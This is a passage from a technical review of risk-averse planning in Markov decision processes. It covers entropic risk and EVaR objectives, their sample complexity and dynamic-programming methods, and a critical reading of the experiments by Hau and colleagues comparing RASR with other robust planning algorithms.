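Mortensen and Talebi ask how many samples a planner needs if he can query a simulator for the next state after any state and action. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the recursive equation. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples that is enough to get every value right to within ε with high probability is on the order of

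SA · exp(2α/(1−γ)) / (ε²(1−γ)²α²).

To guarantee a policy within ε of the best, their bound is larger by a factor of S or 1/(1−γ)², whichever is smaller. They also prove that, for sufficiently small ε, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

SA · exp(α/(1−γ)) / (ε²α²)

samples in the worst case, whether it is to learn values or a policy.

The corresponding requirement for a risk-neutral problem, SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), has no exponential factor. At γ = 0.9 and α = 1, that factor is about 22,000 in the lower bound and about 485 million in the upper bound. At α = 0.1, the values are 2.7 and 7.4. The exponents in the two bounds differ by a factor of 2, and this gap remains unresolved, so the true factor could be anywhere between them.

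A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose one action leads either to a state worth 1/(1−γ) or, with a small probability q, to a state worth 0. The ERM of the result is

−(1/α) · log( q + (1−q) · exp(−α/(1−γ)) ).

The probability q begins to matter at about exp(−α/(1−γ)), which is one in 22,000 when γ = 0.9 and α = 1. A planner who has seen only a few thousand transitions has probably never seen a bad transition that rare.

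The theorems cover only the recursive objective, but the same difficulty arises for the ERM of the total return, because its first step also applies the full risk level α to values that may range almost as widely. A Bayesian planner faces it too, because with so few observations the estimate of q comes mostly from the prior.

### Total reward without discounting

When γ = 1, the scaling rule has nothing to do and the Bellman equation becomes

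v(s) = max over a of ERM^α[ r(s, a) + v(S′) ].

The risk level stays constant, but the objective is still the ERM of the total reward, without the distortion of the recursive version. This suits problems that end on their own, such as a game, a delivery or a course of treatment. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su et al., AAAI 2025) shows that stationary policies are then optimal even though the horizon has no fixed limit, and gives exponential versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming for computing them.

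The main condition is that the MDP is transient, meaning that the run eventually ends whichever policy the planner follows. Rewards may be positive or negative. The ERM can be minus infinity even in a transient MDP. Suppose a machine costs 1 a day to run and breaks down for good with probability 0.1 each day. Its expected total cost is 10. The chance that it lasts n days falls in proportion to 0.9^n, while the weight that ERM puts on a cost of n grows as exp(αn). The ERM is therefore finite only if 0.9 · exp(α) is less than 1, which requires α below about 0.105. At α = 0.1 the ERM is −30.3, and at α = 0.11 it is minus infinity. If the ERM is minus infinity under every policy, it cannot rank them. Discounting prevents this by bounding the total cost, which never exceeds 10 with a discount factor of 0.9.

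In risk-neutral planning, a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of stopping after each step, and people often justify discounting this way. Under ERM, the two are no longer equivalent. A planner who takes a reward of 0.4 at every step has a certain discounted return of 4. If rewards count in full but the run stops with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected total is still 4, but its ERM at α = 2 is only 1.29 because the run may stop early. The planner also never switches to the gamble, since the risk level stays at 2. The falling risk level is therefore right only for a planner who values later rewards less. If γ stands for a chance of stopping, the planner should use the total-reward objective.

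| Objective | Risk level at step t, in current units | The same level in today's units | Is a stationary policy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM of the discounted return | αγ^t | α | not in general |
| Recursive entropic risk | α | α/γ^(t+1) | yes |
| ERM of the undiscounted total | α | α | yes, if the run always ends and the optimum is finite |

### Earlier work on exponential utility

Hau and colleagues' claim to the first exact dynamic program for ERM in discounted MDPs is too strong. The same policies maximize ERM and expected exponential utility, which researchers have studied in discounted MDPs since the 1970s.

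Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, studied a planner with constant risk aversion, who maximizes expected exponential utility. He showed that optimal policies exist in finite MDPs with an infinite horizon, but need not be stationary. Chung and Sobel (1987), in *Discounted MDP's*, studied both exponential utility and the distribution of the discounted return. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied general certainty equivalents of discounted cost, including exponential utility, over finite and infinite horizons, and reduced the problem to an ordinary MDP with an extended state.

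In the language of utility, the Bellman equation is easy to recognize. Let w_t(s) be the smallest achievable expectation of exp(−α · R), where R is the sum of all rewards from step t onwards, discounted to the start. Then

w_t(s) = min over a of exp(−αγ^t r(s, a)) · E[w_(t+1)(S′)].

Substituting w_t = exp(−αγ^t v_t) turns this into the time-dependent equation for ERM. For a general utility function, the extended state must include the rewards collected so far and the current discount factor. With exponential utility, the collected rewards multiply the value of every action by the same factor, so they don't affect which action is best. The only extra information needed is the discount factor γ^t, which is determined by the time step t.

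The form that Hau and colleagues chose still has advantages. Its values are in the same units as the rewards, and the equation makes it easy to see how the risk level changes and why a risk-neutral policy can take over at step T′. The equation itself is less likely to be new than the explicit error bound for that switch, the combination with a posterior over models, or the use of the ERM solutions to optimize EVaR.

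## Optimizing EVaR by solving many entropic problems

EVaR lacks the tower property, so it has no Bellman equation of its own. But it is the highest value of ERM minus a penalty across risk levels, and every ERM problem has a Bellman equation. Hau and colleagues therefore find the best policy for EVaR by solving ERM problems at a range of risk levels.

### Swapping two maximizations

The planner wants the policy whose return has the highest EVaR:

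max over π of sup over α > 0 of ( ERM^α[R^π] + log(1−β)/α ).

Both operations look for the highest value of the same expression, one over policies and the other over risk levels, so their order doesn't matter. Searching over policies first turns the problem into

sup over α > 0 of h(α), where h(α) = max over π of ERM^α[R^π] + log(1−β)/α.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the planner can compute h at a given level α by solving one ERM problem with dynamic programming and subtracting the penalty −log(1−β)/α. The planner then searches over the single number α.

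CVaR is also a supremum, over a threshold z, so we can swap the maximizations over z and over policies in the same way. But for a fixed z, only shortfalls below z count, so the planner must track the rewards collected so far. The planner needs only the current state and the time step when solving the EVaR problem for a fixed α.

If h is highest at α*, any policy that is optimal for ERM at α* has an EVaR of at least h(α*). This is the maximum possible EVaR, so the policy is also optimal for EVaR. ERM always has an optimal deterministic Markov policy, so EVaR then has one too. If the model is resampled at every step, replacing it with the mean model doesn't change any policy's ERM at any α, so it doesn't change the policy's EVaR either.

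This argument assumes that h reaches its highest value at some finite α, which isn't always true. If the best policy earns 0 for certain, h(α) is log(1−β)/α for large α, which climbs towards 0 without reaching it. In their conference paper, Hau and colleagues assume that the supremum is attained and leave the other case to later work. With a finite horizon, this assumption is unnecessary because there are only finitely many deterministic Markov policies, and one of them is optimal for ERM at each level. The best EVaR among them therefore equals the supremum of h.

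### One EVaR for the whole return

Hau and colleagues list EVaR as the measure for both model error and random outcomes, but they apply it only once, to the total return. The result can differ greatly from an EVaR of conditional EVaRs.

The attempt earns 10 if it succeeds, and its success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. At β = 0.5, the EVaR of the return is 4.2 in the first model and 0 in the second. Applying EVaR again to these two values gives 0, because EVaR equals the worst value whenever that value has probability at least 1 − β. The EVaR of the return over both models together is 1.35.

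Without the tower property, a plan that is optimal at the start can also stop looking optimal partway through, even without discounting. Recall the farmer whose crop earns 10 or fails. With probability 0.25 he gets a bad forecast, after which the crop fails with probability 0.2. Suppose a neighbour offers him 1 for the crop after a bad forecast. Before the forecast, at β = 0.9, keeping the crop whatever the forecast has an EVaR of 1.15, while selling after a bad forecast has an EVaR of 1, so the farmer plans to keep it. If the forecast is bad and he replans at the same β, keeping the crop has an EVaR of 0, so he sells it for 1.

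To carry out his original plan, he must keep using the level from the first search, α ≈ 0.5, at which the crop is still worth 3.17 after a bad forecast. So β applies to the run as a whole, and he can use only α to decide what to do partway through.

### A search with two peaks

For a fixed policy, the expression inside the supremum is concave in 1/α, so a simple uphill search will find the best α. But h is the maximum of these curves over all policies, so it can have several peaks.

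Hau and colleagues prove this with a small example. One action earns 0 for certain. The other earns 1 with probability 0.98 and loses 2 with probability 0.02. (The preprint prints three rewards for the example's four states. The conference paper prints all four, which confirms this reading.) At β = 0.5 the two curves are as follows:

| α | Gamble | 0 for certain | h(α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.521 | −1.386 | −0.521 |
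| 1 | −0.016 | −0.693 | −0.016 |
| 2 | −0.448 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| 4 | −1.195 | −0.173 | −0.173 |
| 10 | −1.678 | −0.069 | −0.069 |

The gamble's curve peaks at about −0.011, near α = 1.07. Beyond α = 1.87, the curve for the certain 0 is higher, and h rises towards 0 as α grows. The certain 0 is therefore optimal, but an uphill search starting at α = 1 will stop at the gamble's peak.

The mistake lowers the value by only 0.011 here, but the loss can be much larger. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the false peak would still have a value of −0.011, and the optimum would be 0.5.

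As with the farmer's crop, EVaR is far more cautious here than CVaR, which values the gamble at 0.88 at the same β.

### A grid with evenly spaced penalties

Since an uphill search is unreliable, Hau and colleagues compute h on a grid of levels and keep the policy with the highest value. For a tolerance of δ, the grid is

α_k = −log(1−β) / (kδ), for k = 1, 2, …, K.

At level α_k the penalty is exactly kδ, so the levels crowd together where α is small and spread out where it is large. The guarantee follows from this spacing. Suppose the best level α* lies between two neighbours on the grid, and take the lower one. ERM never falls when α falls, so the ERM term is at least as high as at α*. The penalty is larger by at most δ. Hence h at the lower neighbour is within δ of the optimum, and so is the EVaR of the policy found there. The same reasoning covers any α* above α₁, where the whole penalty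 is only δ. (The preprint's grid also includes α = ∞, the worst case, but the argument never uses it.)

It remains to decide where the grid can stop. Let w = Δr/(1−γ) be the width of the interval that contains the return. In the worst-case form of ERM, the adversary at level α changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most α²w²/8. At the best finite level for EVaR, it uses exactly the budget of −log(1−β). So α* cannot be lower than √(−8 log(1−β)) / w, and the grid reaches that far down when

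K ≥ √( −log(1−β)/8 ) · Δr / ((1−γ)δ).

With β = 0.99, Δr = 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of δ = 0.1, which is 1% of the range of possible returns, the right-hand side is 75.9. The planner therefore needs 76 levels, from α = 46 down to α = 0.61. A tolerance of 0.01 would require 759 levels.

The grid in the conference paper has the same spacing but extends much further down, to α = 8δ/w². Hau and colleagues show there that lower levels could improve h by at most δ. In the example, the lowest level is 0.008, and the grid has about 5,760 levels, the square of 75.9. Anyone implementing the method can use the preprint's shorter grid.

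With an infinite horizon, each ERM solution adds an error on top of δ, because the planner switches to a risk-neutral policy at some step T′. The conference paper chooses T′ to keep this extra error at most δ as well, so its proof bounds the total error by 2δ, although the theorem states δ. Running the algorithm with half the desired tolerance fixes this. In the example with δ = 0.1, the required T′ ranges from 21 steps at the lowest level to 42 at the highest.

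The total work grows polynomially with 1/δ. CVaR is also coherent and law invariant, yet maximizing it is NP-hard even when the model is known. Hau and colleagues believe theirs was the first polynomial-time approximation for a measure with both properties in discounted MDPs that returns policies without memory. (The expectation and the worst case have both properties as well, but they were never hard to optimize.)

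### Many levels from one backward pass

Solving 76 separate problems repeats a lot of work. To solve the ERM problem at level α, the backward pass computes values for level αγ at step 1, for αγ² at step 2, and so on. If the horizon is infinite and the mean model never changes, the problem that starts at step t with level αγ^t is the same as one that starts at step 0 with that level. A single pass therefore gives h at α, αγ, αγ² and all the levels that follow. To follow the policy for level αγ^t, the planner uses the recorded actions from step t onwards.

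Hau and colleagues mention this shortcut in both papers but do not analyse it. With the shortcut, a level reached late in the pass has fewer steps left before the switch to the risk-neutral policy, though a longer pass fixes this. The levels also form a geometric sequence with ratio γ, whose spacing may be too wide. In the example, neighbouring penalties near the bottom of the range can differ by 0.84, far more than the tolerance of 0.1.

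The planner can fill the gaps by running several passes from slightly different starting levels. By the argument used for the grid, nine passes of about 65 steps each are enough in the example. They take roughly 600 backward steps in total, compared with about 1,900 for the 76 separate problems. The shortcut works best when γ is close to but below 1, because the levels are closer together. It doesn't work at γ = 1, where the risk level no longer falls.

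### Finding every policy that is optimal at some level

Neighbouring levels on a fine grid usually give the same policy. The two-action example has only two optimal policies, the gamble below α = 1.87 and the certain 0 above it. Marthe and colleagues look for the breakpoints, the levels at which the optimal policy changes. This gives a list of policies and the levels at which each is optimal, which they call the optimality front. They prove that it is finite for a finite horizon.

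Their algorithm, DOLFIN, works backwards through the steps and stores the whole distribution of the return, so that it can evaluate ERM at any level. In each state it starts at α = 0 and moves up. A theorem uses the best action's lead over the other actions to give a distance within which the best action cannot change, and the algorithm jumps by that distance. Take the earlier choice between a certain 0.4 and a fair gamble on 1 or 0, made once. At α = 0 the gamble leads by 0.1, and the theorem guarantees that it stays ahead up to α = 0.2. The true breakpoint is at 0.82, so the guarantee is valid but conservative. The jumps shrink as the lead shrinks, and near a breakpoint the algorithm moves in small fixed increments.

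Marthe and colleagues also prove that in an MDP with randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in just one state at one step. Their results are for undiscounted rewards, but they allow rewards to depend on the step. This covers discounting over a finite horizon, since the discount factor can be included in each step's reward.

Once the planner has the front, they can optimize EVaR for any β by computing the EVaR of each policy on it and choosing the best. Each computation requires only a one-dimensional search over a curve with no local maxima other than the global one. The planner can also rank these policies by a measure they care about more, such as CVaR or the probability of falling below a threshold.

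Marthe and colleagues tested this on an inventory problem with room for 10 items, over 10 steps. The front contained 20 policies. The one with the best CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes scored 32.54, less than 1% above the 32.28 from optimizing EVaR. The risk-neutral policy scored 31.45.

The differences were larger for the probability of earning at most a quarter of the best expected return:

| Policy | Probability of falling to the threshold |
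|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.11 in 10,000 |
| Best by the exponential bound | 0.23 in 10,000 |
| Best on the front | 0.13 in 10,000 |
| Best when the policy may use past rewards | 0.006 in 10,000 |

The "exponential bound" is the Chernoff bound from which EVaR is derived. The last row shows the limit of the approach, which is that every policy on the front ignores the rewards collected so far. A planner who wants to stay above a threshold does much better if he knows how close he is to it. According to Marthe and colleagues, this difference in performance can become insignificant when rewards are rare.

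Their method needed up to 15 times fewer ERM evaluations than a uniform grid to locate the breakpoints to a given accuracy. Its running time depends heavily on the number of breakpoints, but they give no general bound on that number.

### Learning from observed transitions

All of these methods need the transition probabilities. Q-learning is a standard method that works without them. It keeps an estimate q of the value of each action in each state. After every observed transition, it moves q towards a target, which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. In risk-neutral Q-learning, each move is proportional to the difference between the target and q, so q settles at the average target.

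ERM is not an average of targets, but it is the number q that minimizes

E[ (exp(−α(X − q)) − 1)/α + X − q ].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives E[exp(−α(X − q))] = 1, which is the definition of ERM rearranged. A learner can thus take small steps downhill on this expression, using one observed target x at a time:

q ← q + η · (1 − exp(−α(x − q))),

where η is a small step size. For the farmer's crop at α = 0.5, the estimate should settle at 5.75. At that value, a good harvest moves q up by 0.88η and a failed one moves it down by 16.7η. Failures are 19 times rarer but have 19 times the effect, so the moves balance.

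In *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su and colleagues (2025) use this property to build a Q-learning algorithm for undiscounted total reward and prove that it converges to the optimal values. For EVaR, the learner estimates values at several risk levels and picks the best, as in the grid method. High levels at which ERM is minus infinity don't affect EVaR, because it takes the highest value over all levels. For the machine that runs until it breaks down, ERM is minus infinity at α = 0.11, but EVaR at β = 0.9 is about −47, reached near α = 0.085.

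A learner that only observes the real system has no posterior over models, so the algorithm guards only against random outcomes. If a simulator instead resamples the model from the posterior before each transition, the same algorithm learns the joint objective, covering both random outcomes and model error, for that resampled model.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

A different approach to CVaR and EVaR adds the current risk level to the state and updates it after every transition. Chow and colleagues used it for CVaR, and others later adapted it to EVaR. It is appealing because it yields a Bellman equation for CVaR itself. However, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can give suboptimal policies for both measures no matter how fine the grid of risk levels is, contrary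 to earlier claims that a fine enough grid made it optimal.

A small example shows the problem. A farmer is assigned field A or field B with equal probability. Field B earns 6. In field A, he can take 5 for certain or gamble, with equal chances of earning 0 or 20. He wants to maximize CVaR at β = 0.5, which is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Taking the 5 is optimal, because the worst half is then all 5s and CVaR is 5, whereas if he gambles, the worst half is split equally between 0 and 6 and CVaR is 3.

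The method that tracks risk levels considers how much of the worst half comes from each field. Let y be the fraction from field A. Since A also has a probability of one half, y is the share of A's own outcomes that counts, and this becomes the new risk level in A. The certain 5 contributes 5y, the gamble contributes 20(y − ½) once y exceeds ½ and nothing before that, and field B contributes 6(1 − y). For each y the method picks the better action in A, and then it looks for the worst y:

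min over y of ( max( 5y, 20(y − ½) ) + 6(1 − y) ) = 5.33, at y = 2/3.

This is more than any policy can achieve. The calculation lets the farmer choose a different action for each y, as though he could see which outcomes made up the worst half before choosing. But he has to choose first, and the worst half depends on his choice. The minimum of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the minima, and the two are equal only if the problem has a saddle point. Hau, Delage and colleagues found that earlier work had assumed a saddle point that may not exist.

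An inflated value leads to bad decisions elsewhere. Suppose the farmer could first decline both fields and accept a guaranteed 5.2. The method would compare 5.2 with 5.33 and choose the fields, whose true value is at most 5. A finer grid would not help, because this calculation already allows every y between 0 and 1.

For CVaR, the method at least evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but Hau and colleagues note in the conference paper that even this can fail for EVaR. The EVaR adversary has one KL budget for the whole run and can freely divide what is left after the first step among the next states. An update rule modelled on CVaR's fixes that division in advance. If the outcome from one of the next states is certain, any budget assigned to that state is wasted, and the calculated EVaR can be too high.

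The search over α avoids both errors because it only swaps the order of two maximizations. VaR avoids them for a similar reason. The VaR of a return is the highest threshold that the planner can guarantee by dividing the permitted probability of failure among the next states. The planner chooses this division to maximize the threshold, so there is no adversary's minimization to swap with the maximization over actions. Hau, Delage and colleagues confirm that tracking the risk level is correct for VaR.

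Knowing the current risk level may not be enough to choose an action. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an MDP in which runs with starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a tracked level of 0.5. Each starting level requires a different action there, so no policy based only on the state and the tracked level can be optimal for all three.

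## What the experiments measured

Hau and colleagues tested the EVaR version of RASR on three small simulated problems from earlier papers on robust planning. They focused on EVaR because they consider it more practical than ERM.

### Three test problems

In river-swim, a swimmer can stay at one end of a river for a small reward or swim against the current towards a much larger reward at the other end. The uncertainty about the model is small but has a large effect on the return, so the problem tests whether a method is cautious enough.

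The population problem, which is about controlling pests, tests whether a method is too cautious, because the uncertainty about the model is large but makes little difference to the return. Hau and colleagues cite *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Russel and Petrik, 2019) as their source for the problem. In that paper, a manager sees only a noisy estimate of the number of pests and repeatedly decides whether to apply a treatment that slows their growth. The treatment and a large pest population both cost him money, so the scores are negative.

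In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lobo and colleagues built a version with 51 population levels and five pesticides of increasing strength. They recorded 300 transitions from a single run, fitted a growth model to them, and drew 100 plausible models from the posterior.

The third problem, inventory, resembles the heater shop on a larger scale and combines the features of the other two.

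For each method, Hau and colleagues computed a policy and simulated 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. They scored each policy by the EVaR at β = 0.99 of its discounted return. They resampled the model at every step, so simulating only the mean model would have given the same scores, apart from sampling error. No test kept one model fixed throughout a run, so the experiments can't show how well RASR protects a planner whose model is wrong in the same way at every step.

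### Too little and too much caution

Hau and colleagues compared RASR with seven other methods. One keeps the risk level constant over time instead of letting it fall. The others come from earlier papers. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian and colleagues, 2021), for example, aims for a high VaR over models, as does Russel and Petrik's method.

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
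|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Constant risk level | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| Derman and colleagues | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| Russel and Petrik | 45 | −8,874 | 257 |
| Behzadian and colleagues | 34 | −8,731 | 281 |
| Lobo and colleagues | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| Chow and colleagues | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |

Derman and colleagues' method, which is neutral to the risks from both random outcomes and model error, is not cautious enough for river-swim. According to the preprint's appendix, its return is at least 50 in 90% of runs but averages 11 in the worst 1%. RASR averages 50 in its worst 1%.

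On the population problem, the same risk-neutral method comes close to RASR. The four methods that are averse only to model error do worse, scoring between −8,628 and −8,874, even though the measure used, EVaR at 99%, is itself cautious. Hau and colleagues conclude that these methods put too much weight on model uncertainty and so choose policies that are too conservative.

RASR does well on both of these problems, while every other method does badly on at least one. The inventory problem shows less difference between the methods, since six of the seven others score within 14 of RASR.

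The constant-level method matches RASR on river-swim but scores 1,271 lower on the population problem. Hau and colleagues take this as evidence that the risk level should fall over time. However, they ran both this method and Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's with the α that was best for RASR. They meant this to be fair, because neither method has a confidence level that could be set to 99%. But an α that suits a falling risk level may be far too high for a constant one. Letting each method search for its own α would have been fairer.

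### What RASR's lead means

The experiments score policies by EVaR, which RASR maximizes, while the other methods maximize something else. If the model is resampled, the theory guarantees that no policy can have a higher EVaR than RASR's, apart from approximation error, so RASR's first place is mainly a check that the algorithm works. The gaps between RASR's scores and the others are more informative because they show how much EVaR a planner loses by optimizing another objective, though they don't show that EVaR is the right objective.

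The experiments also tested some competing methods under conditions they weren't designed for. The methods of Russel and Petrik, Behzadian and colleagues, and Lobo and colleagues assume a fixed model, but the experiments redrew the model at every step. A precaution that is wasteful in that setting may be worthwhile when the same model error lasts for a whole run.

Not every row compares joint with separate treatment of the two risks. Chow and colleagues' method was given the mean model, so with resampling it also covers both risks, using CVaR. The same is true of the constant-level method. Their lower scores reflect a different risk measure or algorithm. None of the competing methods was originally a joint method like the one in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), which optimizes the CVaR of the return while keeping a posterior over models.

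### Other risk measures

VaR and CVaR provide a harder test, because RASR doesn't maximize either. The appendix reports both, along with EVaR, at 90%, 95% and 99%. These figures come from a smaller simulation, with 10,000 runs of 500 steps. At 99%, the results for five of the methods are:

| Method | Population: VaR | CVaR | EVaR | Inventory: VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | −4,059 | −5,349 | −6,387 | 307 | 301 | 295 |
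| Constant risk level | −6,397 | −7,534 | −8,127 | 306 | 300 | 295 |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | −6,978 | −7,956 | −8,474 | 306 | 300 | 296 |
| Derman and colleagues | −3,976 | −5,450 | −7,197 | 303 | 294 | 282 |
| Chow and colleagues | −6,131 | −6,822 | −7,489 | 308 | 300 | 289 |

RASR has the best CVaR on both problems, and on the population problem it beats Chow and colleagues' method, which targets CVaR, by a wide margin. But Derman and colleagues' method has a better VaR on the population problem (−3,976 against −4,059), and Chow and colleagues' method has a slightly better VaR on inventory. At 95%, Chow and colleagues' method also has the better inventory CVaR (313 against 312), and at 90%, the constant-level method has the better population VaR (−566 against −623). These differences are small, and they don't contradict the theory, which gives no guarantees about VaR or CVaR.

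On the inventory problem, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's method had a higher EVaR than RASR, 296 against 295. RASR maximizes EVaR, so its lower result must come from sampling error, rounding or the approximations in the algorithm. In the larger simulation, RASR was ahead by 4.

### Sensitivity to rare runs

EVaR at 99% is hard to estimate by simulation because it can depend heavily on very rare losses. Suppose a policy loses 1,000 once in 10,000 runs and returns 0 otherwise. Its CVaR at 99% is −10, but its EVaR is about −574, because a KL budget of −log(0.01) = 4.6 is enough to raise the probability of the loss from 0.01% to 57%.

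A simulation of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing this loss, in which case the estimated EVaR is 0. With 100,000 runs, about ten would contain the loss, and the estimate would typically fall between −550 and −590. But the larger simulation has the same problem with rarer events. A loss that occurs in only one of the 100,000 runs can receive a weight of 46%.

On the population problem, RASR's EVaR is −7,020 in the larger simulation and −6,387 in the smaller one. That difference of 633 is greater than RASR's lead of 218 over the runner-up in the larger simulation. Seven of the eight methods score better in the smaller simulation, which fits the explanation that the smaller simulation missed some rare, very bad runs. Chow and colleagues' method scores worse and drops from second place to third, behind Derman and colleagues' method.

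The runs also differ in length, but this probably matters little. If γ is 0.9, as in Lobo and colleagues' version of the problem, rewards after step 500 have practically no weight.

Hau and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, and RASR comes first on the population problem in both. But they give no error bars, so a reader can't tell which of the smaller gaps are real. The gap of more than 1,000 between RASR and the methods that guard only against model error is much larger than any change between simulations. RASR's lead over Derman and colleagues' method is less certain, at 239 in one simulation and 810 in the other.

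### The grid and the running times

Hau and colleagues ran the experiments with the single-pass shortcut, starting from α = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, instead of the theorem's grid of risk levels. At γ = 0.9, each penalty is 11% larger than the one before, so the policy can fall short of the best EVaR by up to 11% of the penalty at the best level. The loss is probably much smaller, because the curve is usually flat near its peak, but the theorem's tolerance δ doesn't apply to these results.

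The length of the pass is less of a concern. At γ = 0.9, the pass has 250 steps and reaches a level of 0.001 near step 160, about 90 steps before the switch to the risk-neutral policy.

The single pass also helps to explain why RASR was so fast. Hau and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for computing the policies:

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | under 2 | 24 | under 7 |
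| Constant risk level | 27 | 175 | 186 |
| Chow and colleagues | 69 | 861 | 572 |
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | 1,117 | 110,306 | 9,977 |

The longest time is almost 31 hours. Hau and colleagues call RASR the most practical method available for its purpose, but they give no times for the other four rivals, and RASR would have taken longer with the theorem's grid. Its advantage over Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's method is still so large that the slower grid would hardly affect that comparison.

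### Later tests

No one appears to have independently replicated the three tests. In their conference paper, Hau and colleagues replaced them with new tests on five problems with known models. The mean-model result implies that such tests are as relevant to RASR under resampling as the original ones.

Hau and colleagues scored these policies by their EVaR at 90% over 100,000 simulated runs. This time they used an optimized grid and solved a separate ERM problem at each level. They marked which results lay within a 95% confidence interval of the best, and published the exact specification of each problem.

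| Problem | EVaR method | Risk-neutral | Evenly spaced risk levels | Constant risk level | Chow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −6.73 | −6.53 | −6.87 | −10.00 | −7.06 |
| Gambler's ruin | 5.34 | 2.29 | 5.37 | 4.17 | 3.64 |
| Inventory 1 | 67.4 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 64.6 | 49.0 |
| Inventory 2 | 189 | 186 | 189 | 188 | 82 |
| River-swim | 303 | 300 | 303 | 217 | 93 |

The constant-level method now searched the grid for its own α, which removes the main objection to the earlier comparison. It still did worse on every problem. On machine replacement, it had a guaranteed loss of 10, whereas the EVaR method lost about 1 on average and had an EVaR of −6.73. This is better evidence for the falling risk level than the population result in the preprint.

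Evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 10 do about as well as the optimized grid on four problems but much worse on the first inventory problem. The best α for that problem probably lies between 0 and the first positive value.

The risk-neutral policy scores 0.20 better than the EVaR method on machine replacement, well within the tolerance of 2 that Hau and colleagues set for that problem. It comes within 3 of the EVaR method on the second inventory problem and on river-swim, so risk aversion helps little on three of the five problems. Risk aversion clearly helps on the first inventory problem, where the EVaR method's average return is 14 lower (114 against 128) but its EVaR is about 27 higher.

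When Hau and colleagues scored the same policies by CVaR at 90%, the EVaR method beat Chow and colleagues' method on four of the five problems. The exception was gambler's ruin, where the EVaR method scored 7.87 and Chow and colleagues' method scored 8.27. The EVaR method took between 1 and 7 seconds per problem, while Chow and colleagues' method took up to 13 minutes.

Marthe and colleagues independently compared the methods on an inventory problem, also with a known model. They report results for the worst 5% and 10% of outcomes. At the 10% level, optimizing EVaR gave a CVaR of 35.46, compared with 34.68 for the risk-neutral policy and 33.80 for CVaR applied step by step. Every method except the step-by-step one had a VaR of 40 at that level. These results support using EVaR as a substitute for CVaR when the model is known, but it raised CVaR by only about 2% over risk-neutral planning.

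Other later experiments don't compare RASR with other methods. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses river-swim, population and inventory problems again, but RASR is not among the methods it lists. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* simulates 7,000 runs of gambler's ruin to show how the EVaR level changes the gambler's behaviour. At β = 0.8, he always quits with the money he has.

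## Models that are unknown but do not change

A planner with little data usually believes that one set of transition probabilities is correct but that he hasn't identified it yet. Sometimes a problem falls between a fixed and a changing model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes an automated taxi service that faces unknown traffic conditions each morning and learns about them as it drives. If the conditions last all day and a run is one day's driving, the model can change between runs but is fixed within each one.

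When the model is unknown but fixed, the tower property still merges the two ERMs of the joint objective into one. But the mean model no longer gives the right distribution of returns, so the reduction that made RASR easy to solve no longer works.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success probability is either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Let α = 1, with no discounting.

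Under resampling, the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.7, so the ERM of n steps is n times the ERM of one step, which is 0.584. If the model is fixed, the steps are independent only within each model, and the ERM is

−log( 0.5 · (0.1 + 0.9 · e⁻¹)^n + 0.5 · (0.5 + 0.5 · e⁻¹)^n ).

| Steps | Expected return | ERM, resampled | ERM, fixed | ERM if 0.5 is known to be correct |
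|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.169 | 1.118 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 7 | 5.84 | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| 100 | 70 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Over a single step, resampling the model and keeping it fixed give the same result. Over two steps, both attempts fail with probability 0.09 under resampling but 0.13 with a fixed model, because a first failure makes the lower success probability more likely, which in turn makes a second failure more likely. Over ten steps, the chance of three successes or fewer is 1.1% under resampling and 8.6% with a fixed model. A planner who uses the mean model therefore gets the expected return right but understates the risk.

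When the model is unknown but fixed, the part of the variance due to random outcomes grows in proportion to n, the number of steps, and the part due to uncertainty about the model grows in proportion to n². Over ten steps, these parts are 1.7 and 4. If the model is redrawn at each step, the total variance is only 2.1, because good and bad draws partly cancel out.

Suppose a Dirichlet posterior has parameters that sum to N, which is roughly the number of observations behind it. In a count of how often some event happens in n independent trials, the variance from model uncertainty is n/N times the variance from luck. The heater shop's posterior for a full shelf has N = 10. Over 20 mornings with a full shelf, the number of days without a sale has a standard deviation of 3.7 if the model is fixed and 2.2 if it is resampled. With ten times the evidence and the same mean model, the fixed-model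 figure drops to 2.4. The width of the posterior therefore affects the spread when the model is fixed, though not under resampling, and the effect is largest when the run is long compared with the record.

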